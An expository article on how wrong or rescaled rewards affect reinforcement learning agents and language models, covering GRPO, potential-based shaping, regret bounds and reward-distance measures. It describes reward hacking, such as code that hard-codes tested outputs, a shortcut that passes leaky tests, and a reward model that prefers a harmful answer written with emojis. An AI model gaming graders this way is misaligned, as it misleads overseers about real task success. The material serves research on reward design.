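# How reward errors and reward scale affect what reinforcement learning agents learn

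## How reward trains an agent and how a reward can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a number called the reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, since about 2019, language models. The reward stands in for something the designer wants, such as a won game or a working piece of software. It can be a poor stand-in in two ways. It may be wrong, giving high scores to some bad outcomes or low scores to some good ones. Its size is also largely a matter of convention, since in most tasks the designer has no particular reason to award 1 point for success rather than 100.

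The true reward is the score that captures what the designer wants. It is often unavailable during training because computing it is impossible or takes too many resources. The proxy reward is the score the agent trains on instead.

### States, actions, return and value

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic terms with the example of a thermostat set to 70°F. The state is the room's current temperature, and the actions are "heater on" and "heater off". The reward is 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it gives a probability for each action in each state. A sensible policy here is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

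At 65 degrees both actions earn 0 on the current step, so the immediate reward gives no reason to prefer either. What separates them is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the room gains a degree with each step of heating and loses a degree with each step without it, and γ is 0.9. A good policy that starts inside the band earns 1 on every step forever, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From 65 degrees, the same policy needs three steps to reach the band, so its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. These expected returns, one per state, make up the value function. If the agent leaves the heater off for one step at 65 degrees and then follows the good policy, its return is only 5.90. If it tossed a coin on that step and then followed the good policy, it would average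 about 6.60. An action's advantage is how much better it does than this average, so "on" has an advantage of +0.69 and "off" has an advantage of −0.69.

### Reward as a target and reward as a multiplier

Learning algorithms use the reward in one of two main ways. Q-learning, the classic example of the value-based approach, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it computes a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′, and moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards it:

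Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. Because each target contains the estimate for the next state, a wrong reward in one state also distorts the estimates for the states that lead to it, and the distortion shrinks by a factor of γ with each step back. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the thermostat's reward 1 at exactly 64 degrees. Hovering around 64 would then give that reward every second step, for a return of about 5.3, while heating on to the proper band would return about 7.6, so the best policy doesn't change. If the same fault makes the reward 2 instead, hovering returns 10.5 and heating on returns 8.6, so a room that starts at 66 degrees or colder stays cold.

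Policy-gradient methods skip the table of estimates and adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. In Lambert's notation the update is

Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of the action, the gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and Ψ is a score for how well things went. A positive Ψ raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. Here the reward is a multiplier on the update, so doubling every reward in the plain version of the method has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

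If Ψ is the raw return and all returns are positive, each update raises the probability of the action the agent tried, and raises it more when the return is higher. This works on average but is noisy. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average return from that state, which turns Ψ into an estimate of the advantage. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected update as long as the baseline does not depend on the action.

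Large updates can make a policy much worse. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, guards against them with ratio clipping. PPO divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Once this ratio has risen above 1 + ε for a rewarded action, or fallen below 1 − ε for a penalised one, the action contributes no further update from that batch. Reward clipping is a different operation that restricts the rewards themselves to a fixed range.

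### From thermostats to language models

For a language model, the policy is the model's distribution over responses. The prompt is treated as the state and the whole response as a single action, so there is usually one reward per response and no discounting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, engineers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, typically a program that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs generated code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

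Training starts from a model that already writes fluently, and designers often want to keep it close to that starting point. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log-probability of a response under the trained policy minus its log-probability under the starting policy, averaged over responses drawn from the trained policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In RLHF, designers usually subtract a multiple of it from the objective as a penalty. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped this penalty, partly because runs got longer and partly because verifier rewards looked harder to over-optimise.

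The most common algorithm in RLVR research is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO normally needs a second network to estimate values. GRPO instead samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. Take eight responses of which two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each fail −0.58. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing.

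Multiplying all the rewards by 100, or adding 7 to each, does not change these advantages. The division also enlarges the advantages of rare successes, so a single pass among eight gets +2.65. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but omits the division, so the scale of the rewards affects its advantages.

### Four faults in one coding task

Lambert gives a small example of a verifiable task in which the model must write a Python function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three unit tests check that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. A program that passes all three earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. Each of the main kinds of reward fault can occur here.

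**Wrong scale or offset.** Giving 100 for a pass, or −1 for a fail, changes the numbers but not which programs are better or by what proportion. Real graders often give different rewards for different kinds of failure too. *CodeRL* (2022) gave −1.0 to a program that does not compile, −0.6 to one that crashes, −0.3 to one that fails any test and +1.0 to one that passes them all. The functional part of the reward in *SecureCodeRL* (2026) runs from 0 to 1. A program gets 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without crashing and 0.6 if it also prints any output, with the remaining 0.4 given in proportion to the tests passed.

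Both schemes rank a crash below a wrong answer and a wrong answer below a full pass, but they can favour different behaviour. Suppose an agent can produce either a safe draft that runs but fails every test or an ambitious draft that passes every test with probability p and otherwise crashes. Under the *CodeRL* numbers, the ambitious draft has the higher expected reward once p exceeds 19%. Under the *SecureCodeRL* numbers, p has to exceed 50%, and with a plain 0-or-1 reward, any p above zero is enough. These thresholds differ because the schemes space the outcomes differently, whereas uniform rescaling would keep the gaps between outcomes in proportion.

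**Random error.** Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define an error as random when, given whether the response is correct, it does not depend on anything else about the task or the response. For example, to handle programs that never finish, the sample grader in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns 0 if the tests take longer than three seconds. On an overloaded machine, a correct fib(n) will occasionally time out. This is a false negative, a correct response that goes unrewarded; a false positive is a wrong response that earns the reward. If the overload affects one run in twenty, correct programs earn 0.95 on average and wrong ones still earn 0. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the gap between these two averages under its statistical name, Youden's index. Here the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.95, but correct programs still earn more,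 and nothing the model writes can cause or prevent the error.

**Systematic error.** If the tests also include fib(40), the textbook solution, in which the function calls itself twice, needs over 300 million calls and will miss a three-second limit on any ordinary machine. The same timeout that caused random errors now fails every correct program written this way. This is an error only if the designer doesn't care about speed. Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic when it depends on the task and the response, so its rate can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid it.

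A reward can also systematically accept wrong programs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used MBPP, a standard set of short Python problems with about three tests per problem, compared with about 105 in an extended version. Test suites this small are common. One shortcut computes Fibonacci numbers from powers of the golden ratio. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, it passes the three original tests but gives wrong answers somewhere above n = 70. A wrong program that passes the short suite will pass it on every attempt, so sampling more attempts does not average out the error.

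GRPO treats a wrong program that passes the tests the same as a correct one, because both have a reward of 1. If eight responses include two correct programs and one false positive, all three get an advantage of +1.29. If the false positive is the only pass, it gets +2.65. An agent can exploit a systematic error in its favour if it can learn to trigger that error. A crude example is a function that returns 0, 1 and 55 for the tested inputs and nonsense for the rest. A loophole has no effect on learning if no sampled response uses it, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, adds that the policy must trigger the error often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.

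**A proxy that measures the wrong thing.** A grader can apply its criterion correctly and still reward the wrong programs, because the criterion is not what the designer cares about. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the fraction of tests passed, which gives the model feedback on partial successes. For the Fibonacci task, a function that returns n passes two of the three tests and earns a fractional reward of 0.67. This score is an accurate count of tests passed but a poor measure of progress towards a working function. The all-or-nothing reward is also incomplete if the designer wants code that is secure or easy to maintain.

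Gupta and Joshi distinguish this fault from verifier error because a more accurate verifier fixes only the latter. The distinction depends on what counts as the true reward. A correct answer reached by bad reasoning is a success if the designer wants only correct answers, but a false positive if the designer also wants sound reasoning.

### Three questions about the damage

Claims that a flawed reward "hurts" training, or that training "tolerates" it, can refer to any of three outcomes.

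Reward errors can slow training. Egashira and colleagues track the average scores that a flawed verifier and a perfect one give during training. They call a run delayed if its score from the perfect verifier stays below that of a clean run during training but ends up about the same. A delayed run needs more computing time to reach that score.

Reward errors can also lower the quality of the final policy. In what Egashira and colleagues call a plateau, the true score rises and then settles below the clean run's level. This can happen when the verifier comes to accept nearly everything the model writes, since the rewards in each group are then equal and the advantages vanish. In a collapse, the true score eventually falls. Theorists measure the shortfall as regret, the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. Researchers cannot detect any of this from the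 proxy reward, which under reward hacking keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Delays and plateaus also look the same in a run that stops early. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors, which mostly just slow learning, do lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty constrains the policy.

Only tests outside the training set can show whether an agent has learned skills that carry over to other tasks. With sound rewards, it often has. *DeepSeekMath* applied reinforcement learning only to questions from two English-language mathematics collections, and the model improved on every benchmark tested, including Chinese ones. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate city streets with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy per step under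 the new rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training the same model to imitate worked examples lowered that accuracy to 1.3%.

A model's performance on its training task can differ from how well its learning transfers to other tasks. A model that settles on the golden-ratio shortcut writes a worse fib(n), but it may have become much better at writing Python that runs and meets a specification. A model that memorises the three tested outputs gets full marks but has learned little that would help with a problem with hidden tests. Language models also start out with many abilities, which makes it harder to tell what training added. Lambert describes RLVR as making behaviour dependable when it works only occasionally in the starting model, so a gain after training may owe a good deal to what the model could already do.

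## Theory: which reward changes are harmless and what small errors cost

Some changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. Others can reduce the true reward the policy earns, but only up to a limit that is easy to calculate. The results below concern the policy that maximises a given reward, whether or not a particular algorithm finds it. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π.

### Scaling and offsets

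Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies every return by c, so J(π) becomes cJ(π). The ranking of policies doesn't change, so the best policy stays the best. Regret is also multiplied by c, so a regret of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing what return was available.

Adding a constant b to the reward at every step is riskier. Over an episode of T steps it adds

b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

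to the return, or b/(1 − γ) if the episode never ends. When all episodes have the same length, or none of them ends, every policy gains the same amount and their order doesn't change. When the agent can affect the length, policies that keep the episode going gain more.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can either end the episode now for a reward of 5 or wait for a reward of 0 per step. Ending now is best. If the designer adds 1 to the reward at every step, ending now gives a return of 6 but waiting forever gives 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the best policy is never to finish. Any bonus above about 0.56 has this effect. A penalty can have the opposite effect. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −5 for falling over, which ends the episode, and 0 for each step it stays up. With a penalty of 1 per step, falling at once gives −6 and staying up forever gives −10, so the best policy is to fall at once.

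This problem doesn't arise for language models trained with one reward per response, because each episode is one step long. The same algebra covers random verifier errors. If a verifier rewards right responses 80% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.7r, where r is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. The offset is 0.1, and the scale of 0.7 is the difference between the two rates, known as Youden's index. The best policy is the same as with a perfect verifier as long as this index is positive. If it is negative, wrong responses earn more reward on average than right ones.

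A reward change that preserves only the ranking of outcomes can change the best policy when chance is involved. For example, the *CodeRL* and *SecureCodeRL* rewards rank outcomes in the same order but favour different drafts. More generally, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that in some environments, a ranking of outcomes without the sizes of their rewards is not enough to determine the best policy.

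### Potential-based shaping

An agent that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly, so designers often add a reward for progress. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm did this for an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for moving forward, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Every round trip therefore adds 1 to the total, so without discounting, enough round trips give more reward than reaching the goal, however large the goal's reward.

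Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard remedy. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4. The round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

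The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. The shaping terms along an episode add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential enters once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the whole order of policies survives. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) add that a nearly optimal policy therefore stays equally near to optimal, and they credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

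Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. But looping cannot raise the total.

In tasks that end, the potential must also be zero in every terminal state, since no later step will subtract it again (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The constant offset went wrong because it broke this condition. In an endless task, adding a constant c is the same as shaping with the potential c/(γ − 1) everywhere (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, 2020). For c = 1 and γ = 0.9, that potential is −10. If the terminal state has potential 0 instead, the shaping term on the final step is 0 − (−10) = 10 rather than 1. Ending now would then return 15 and waiting forever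 10, which restores the original gap of 5.

Shaping changes how fast an agent learns but not which policy is best. Bahrpeyma recounts Wiewiora's result that, in Q-learning with a table of estimates, adding the shaping term has the same effect as starting the table at Φ(s) instead of zero, provided the agent picks actions by comparing estimates within a state. A good potential therefore acts as a good first guess at the value function.

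Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any added term that isn't potential-based, there is some environment and some original reward for which adding it changes the best policy. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can therefore rely only on potential-based terms to leave the best policy unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that this remains true even if the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to choose between the possible ones.

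Many other changes are harmless in a given environment. The thermostat's faulty sensor adds a reward that is not potential-based, because the agent can collect it repeatedly, yet the best policy stayed the same when that reward was 1. An extra penalty on an action that was already a bad choice also does not change the best policy.

Preserving the order of all policies, good and bad, is a stricter requirement. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that identifies the changes that meet it in a given environment: positive scaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its expected reward the same. For example, an action with two equally likely results could give rewards of 0 and 2 instead of 1 and 1.

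### The most that a small error can cost

Suppose the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most ε at every step, whatever the state and action. Let J be the expected return under the true reward and Ĵ the expected return under the proxy. For any policy, the two differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best policy for the proxy. Then

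J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π̂) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The first and last steps each replace one reward with the other, which changes the return by at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle step holds because π̂ does at least as well as π* under the proxy reward. The regret, J(π*) − J(π̂), is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and the regret is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 2. For any γ, an error of 1% of the reward range reduces the return by at most 2% of the largest possible return.

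Regret can reach this limit. For example, suppose two activities have true rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 per step forever, while the proxy gives both 0.50. An agent that chooses the worse activity loses 0.02 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 2 when γ = 0.99. If training is imperfect and the policy falls short of the maximum proxy return by δ, the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ.

Harmless differences do not count towards ε. If the proxy equals c times the true reward, plus valid shaping, plus an error of at most ε, the regret measured in units of the true reward is at most 2ε/(c(1 − γ)). So an error of 1 in a reward scaled to run from 0 to 100 gives the same regret bound as an error of 0.01 in one that runs from 0 to 1.

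The regret limit is useful only if the error is small everywhere, because an error that is small on average can still be large in the situations the agent learns to seek out. Verifiers rarely meet this requirement. For example, a wrong program that reliably passes the tests gets a reward of 1 instead of 0, so ε is 1. The regret limit is then 2/(1 − γ), which is twice the largest possible return, so it rules nothing out. Whether such an error does any damage depends on which responses it favours.

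### Large errors that keep the order

The bound is a worst case, and much larger errors can be harmless. In a one-step choice between two actions, the guarantee covers only errors smaller than half the gap between their true rewards. But the correct choice depends only on which action has the higher reward, so an error that raises the better action's reward or lowers the worse one's makes the better action easier to identify.

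*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) studies this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes its reward. In the paper's example, two arms have true rewards of 20 and 18. The agent's model can represent only pairs of the form 3θ and θ, so its estimate for the first arm is always three times its estimate for the second. The closest estimates it can make are 28.5 and 9.5, which are each off by 8.5, although the true rewards differ by only 2.

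The agent nevertheless always picks the better arm. Least squares sets θ to a weighted average of 20/3 and 18, with weights that depend on how often the agent has tried each arm. Any such average is positive, so 3θ is larger than θ. If the true rewards had been 2 and 3, the best fit would have been off by only 1.75, but the same agent would have settled on the worse arm and lost 1 on every later pull.

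Banerjee and Gopalan call the set of true rewards for which the fitted model always picks the best arm, however often the agent has sampled each one, the robust region. For this model and the first arm, it contains every pair in which the first reward is larger and both are positive. Inside the robust region, two standard algorithms have a total regret that grows only as the square root of the number of pulls when rewards are noisy, so the average loss per pull shrinks towards zero. (A technical condition excludes problems on the region's edge.)

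They extend the idea to tasks with many steps. There, the estimates of long-run return must rank the best action highest in every state. Ranking immediate rewards correctly is not enough, because an error in the size of a later reward can change which action is better now, as it did when the thermostat's sensor gave a reward of 2.

### Scale as temperature

Reward scale stops being a convention when the objective contains something else measured in fixed units. The KL penalty used in RLHF is the standard case. For one prompt, the objective is

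E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where y is a response drawn from the policy π, π₀ is the starting policy and β is the weight of the penalty. Consider the policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this definition gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that for r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

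π* depends on the rewards only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In physics, β would be called a temperature, since a low value concentrates probability on the best outcomes and a high one spreads it out. Adding a constant to every reward still leaves π* unchanged, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z.

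If two responses are equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 1, a penalty weight of β = 1 makes the odds on the better one e to 1, a probability of 73%. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88%. With the original rewards, the probability is 99.995% at β = 0.1 and 52.5% at β = 10. Without a penalty, the best policy would always give the better response, however small the difference in reward.

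The same ratio of reward to β determines how much a reward error matters. Suppose a wrong response starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a faulty verifier gives it a reward of 1 and every other response 0. With β = 1, its probability under the best policy is still below 0.03%. With β = 0.1, or with β = 1 and a reward of 10, it rises to 69%.

Entropy bonuses, common in games and robot control, behave in the same way. They reward a policy for keeping its choice of actions random. In the formula given by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, the best policy under a bonus of weight α chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α). Q_soft is a "soft" version of the action value Q that counts future entropy bonuses as well as future reward. Doubling all the rewards again has the same effect on the best policy as halving α. In a one-step problem, the formula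 matches the KL result for a starting policy that picks every action equally often.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that potential shaping leaves this policy unchanged and that scaling generally does not. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the soft value of every action in a state, so the actions' probabilities stay the same, whereas scaling changes the size of the differences between those values. These effects come from the objective itself and are separate from the numerical problems that large or small rewards can cause in neural networks.

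### Measuring the distance between rewards

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to judge how similar they are, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a reward R and 100R differ greatly in value but rank all policies in the same order. The difference can also be small when the rankings are opposite, as with 0.01R and −0.01R.

Training an agent on each reward and comparing the results takes a lot of computing and can miss differences between the rewards. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on the learned reward correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

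Their alternative is a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward to a standard form that removes shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the average are states and actions drawn at random from distributions the user chooses. If shaping has lowered the rewards for leaving a state s, the term −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount and cancels the change. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exact opposites, and a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so neither of the harmless changes, shaping and positive scaling, affects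 the distance.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of optimising one reward instead of the other is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K covers the possibility that the trained agent visits some transitions much more often than the sample does. If the sample is uniform, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 40,000 for 100 states and 4 actions. The distance then has to be minute before the guarantee means anything.

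STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions that accounts for the environment's dynamics. One version picks any fixed policy, computes its value function V, and replaces each reward with the expected value of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′). This removes shaping and any redistribution of reward among an action's possible next states that keeps its expected reward the same. STARC then divides each resulting function by its norm and measures the distance between them. When there is only one state and the fixed policy picks actions uniformly, this procedure subtracts the mean reward and divides by a multiple of the standard deviation, which is GRPO's advantage formula up to a constant factor.

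Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives upper and lower limits on worst-case regret. Optimising one reward can therefore do much harm as measured by the other if the distance between them is large, but not if it is small. Any other distance that gives both limits must agree with STARC up to constant factors. They also argue that EPIC gives neither limit under their definition of regret, which considers all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones.

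The disagreement is partly about what the distance is for. Gleave and colleagues wanted one that works even when the agent will be used in an unfamiliar environment, and they noted that no such distance can set a lower limit on regret. If the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, every policy earns the same return, so even opposite rewards cause no regret. STARC obtains its lower limit by fixing the environment in advance, so users have to know the dynamics and recompute the distance when they change. Both approaches require access to the true reward or a good substitute for it.

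### Errors in rewards inferred from people

When engineers can't write the reward down, they often infer it from human behaviour. They assume a model of how people act given what they want, then look for the reward that makes the observed actions most likely. The usual model is "noisy rationality", in which people choose better actions with higher probability. Real people are also short-sighted and misjudge physics, and errors in the model lead to errors in the inferred reward.

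*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how a small error in the human model affects the inferred reward. Its first theorem shows that, for any finite set of observations in a task with continuous actions, there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters is more than half its maximum possible value.

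The construction changes the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data set. With continuous actions, these points have almost no probability, so the change is tiny by any overall measure, but the inference uses only these points. Hong and colleagues consider such a human unlikely in practice.

Hong and colleagues then add a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a person prefers an option, raising its reward further does not make them switch away from it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't turn to vanilla because chocolate got better. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most (2/c) times the KL divergence between the real and assumed human policies, averaged over the states the human visits, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving this divergence therefore halves the bound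 on the squared error. Hong and colleagues also found simple navigation problems that violate the condition.

The result can also be applied to particular biases. For a short-sighted human, the divergence is at most proportional to the difference between the human's discount factor and the assumed one, but the constants can make this bound very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a real one of 0.98, the bound is 400, although no policy can diverge from a uniform choice among four actions by more than 1.4.

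Experimental results were more encouraging than these constants. Small errors in the human model went with small errors in the inferred reward, both in three small grid worlds with simulated biases and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft onto a landing pad. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The estimate of the pad's location steadily improved as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour.

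A wrong model of how a person makes decisions can harm reward inference more than the person's own mistakes do. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption increased the loss by much more than the loss varied between types of irrationality. In one grid world, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes the person plans further ahead concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the better one.

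Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward's parameters instead of regret, reasoning that some environments amplify small disagreements between rewards. This caution is necessary when a slight change in the parameters can change the reward sharply. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of parameter error, the uniform bound applies with ε equal to L times that error. The regret is then at most 2L/(1 − γ) times the parameter error in any environment with discount factor γ.

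## Theory: why optimising hard can magnify a small error

The uniform bound guarantees low regret only if the reward error is small everywhere, but engineers who fit a reward model can usually check only its average error on data like those they collected. Training then shifts the policy towards the responses the reward model scores highest, which can include ones that were rare or absent in the data.

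*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a railway junction where two trains are approaching and an agent sets two switches. The values below run from 0 to 1.

| Final state | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
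| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is wrong about one of the four states, but that state has the highest proxy reward. Each extra switch doubles the number of states, so with 20 switches a single wrong state would make up less than a millionth of them.

The harm depends on how hard the agent optimises. Suppose the starting policy causes a crash once in 10,000 times and otherwise picks the other three states equally often, so the average true reward starts at 0.67. Training uses a KL penalty with weight β. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy raises the average to 0.89 by nearly always letting both trains go straight. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy usually causes the crash, and the average falls to 0.12. Without a penalty, the average is 0.

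Cross and colleagues also consider worlds whose states vary continuously, where a designer accepts a proxy only if it rarely differs noticeably from the true reward. They prove that for any true reward, and however rare the designer requires such differences to be, some acceptable proxy is highest exactly where the true reward is lowest. The proof constructs this proxy by adding a spike to the true reward at its lowest point, thin enough for the proxy to pass the test. Cross and colleagues concede that such a proxy is not very natural, and that they show only that it exists. Estimating its probability would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce.

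### Low average error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when a low average error guarantees a good policy. For a given error tolerance and regret limit, they call a data distribution safe if every reward model within the tolerance leads to a policy with regret below the limit. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has a low average error but the policy that scores best under it has high regret.

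The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Suppose it has three possible responses to such a request: a refusal, with a true reward of 1, and two harmful answers, each with a true reward of 0. One harmful answer is in plain English, and the other has a cat emoji in place of every space. In the training data, 60% of responses are the refusal, 39.99% are the plain English answer and 0.01% are the emoji answer. If the reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the emoji answer a reward of 1.1, its average error is 0.0001 × 1.1 = 0.00011. The policy that maximises this learned reward gives the emoji answer every time, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

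In the same example, a small enough average error guarantees that the best policy refuses. A harmful answer can only win if the model's errors close the gap of 1 between it and the refusal. The smallest average error that can do this is 0.0001, which comes from overrating the emoji answer by 1. Below that, the best policy refuses. Fluri and colleagues prove in general that if the data give every state and action some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. However, the error they require shrinks with the probability of the rarest case. In a realistic task, some cases are so rare that no feasible amount of training would make the error small enough.

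Collecting more varied data may not help. If a harmful answer can be written in more than 1,000 styles, at least one style must make up less than 0.1% of the data, however the designer chooses the data. A reward model can then favour that style and still stay within an error tolerance of 0.001. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is safe when there are enough bad policies that visit entirely different states and actions from one another.

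They also prove a version for RLHF, with its preference comparisons and KL penalty. The penalty makes it harder to raise the probability of a rare response, but the extra reward needed grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. Suppose the starting policy nearly always refuses and gives the emoji answer once in a million times. With β = 1, the reward model would have to score that answer about 14.8 to make it as likely as a refusal. If the data come from the same policy, that score adds only 0.000015 to the average error. For an answer that starts at one in a billion, the score needed is 21.7 and the average error is only 0.00000002. Capping the reward model's output at 1 would prevent this, since the emoji answer could score no higher than the refusal.

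These are worst-case results. One bad reward model is enough to make a data distribution unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they call their results "weak evidence" that current alignment techniques are too immature for high-stakes use. A reward model that has learned to penalise plain harmful answers may well penalise the emoji version too. But an agent can try many styles. If the reward model misjudges one style in 10,000, a million styles contain about 100 loopholes, and the practical risk depends on whether training samples any of them.

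### Proxies that are safe at any level of optimisation

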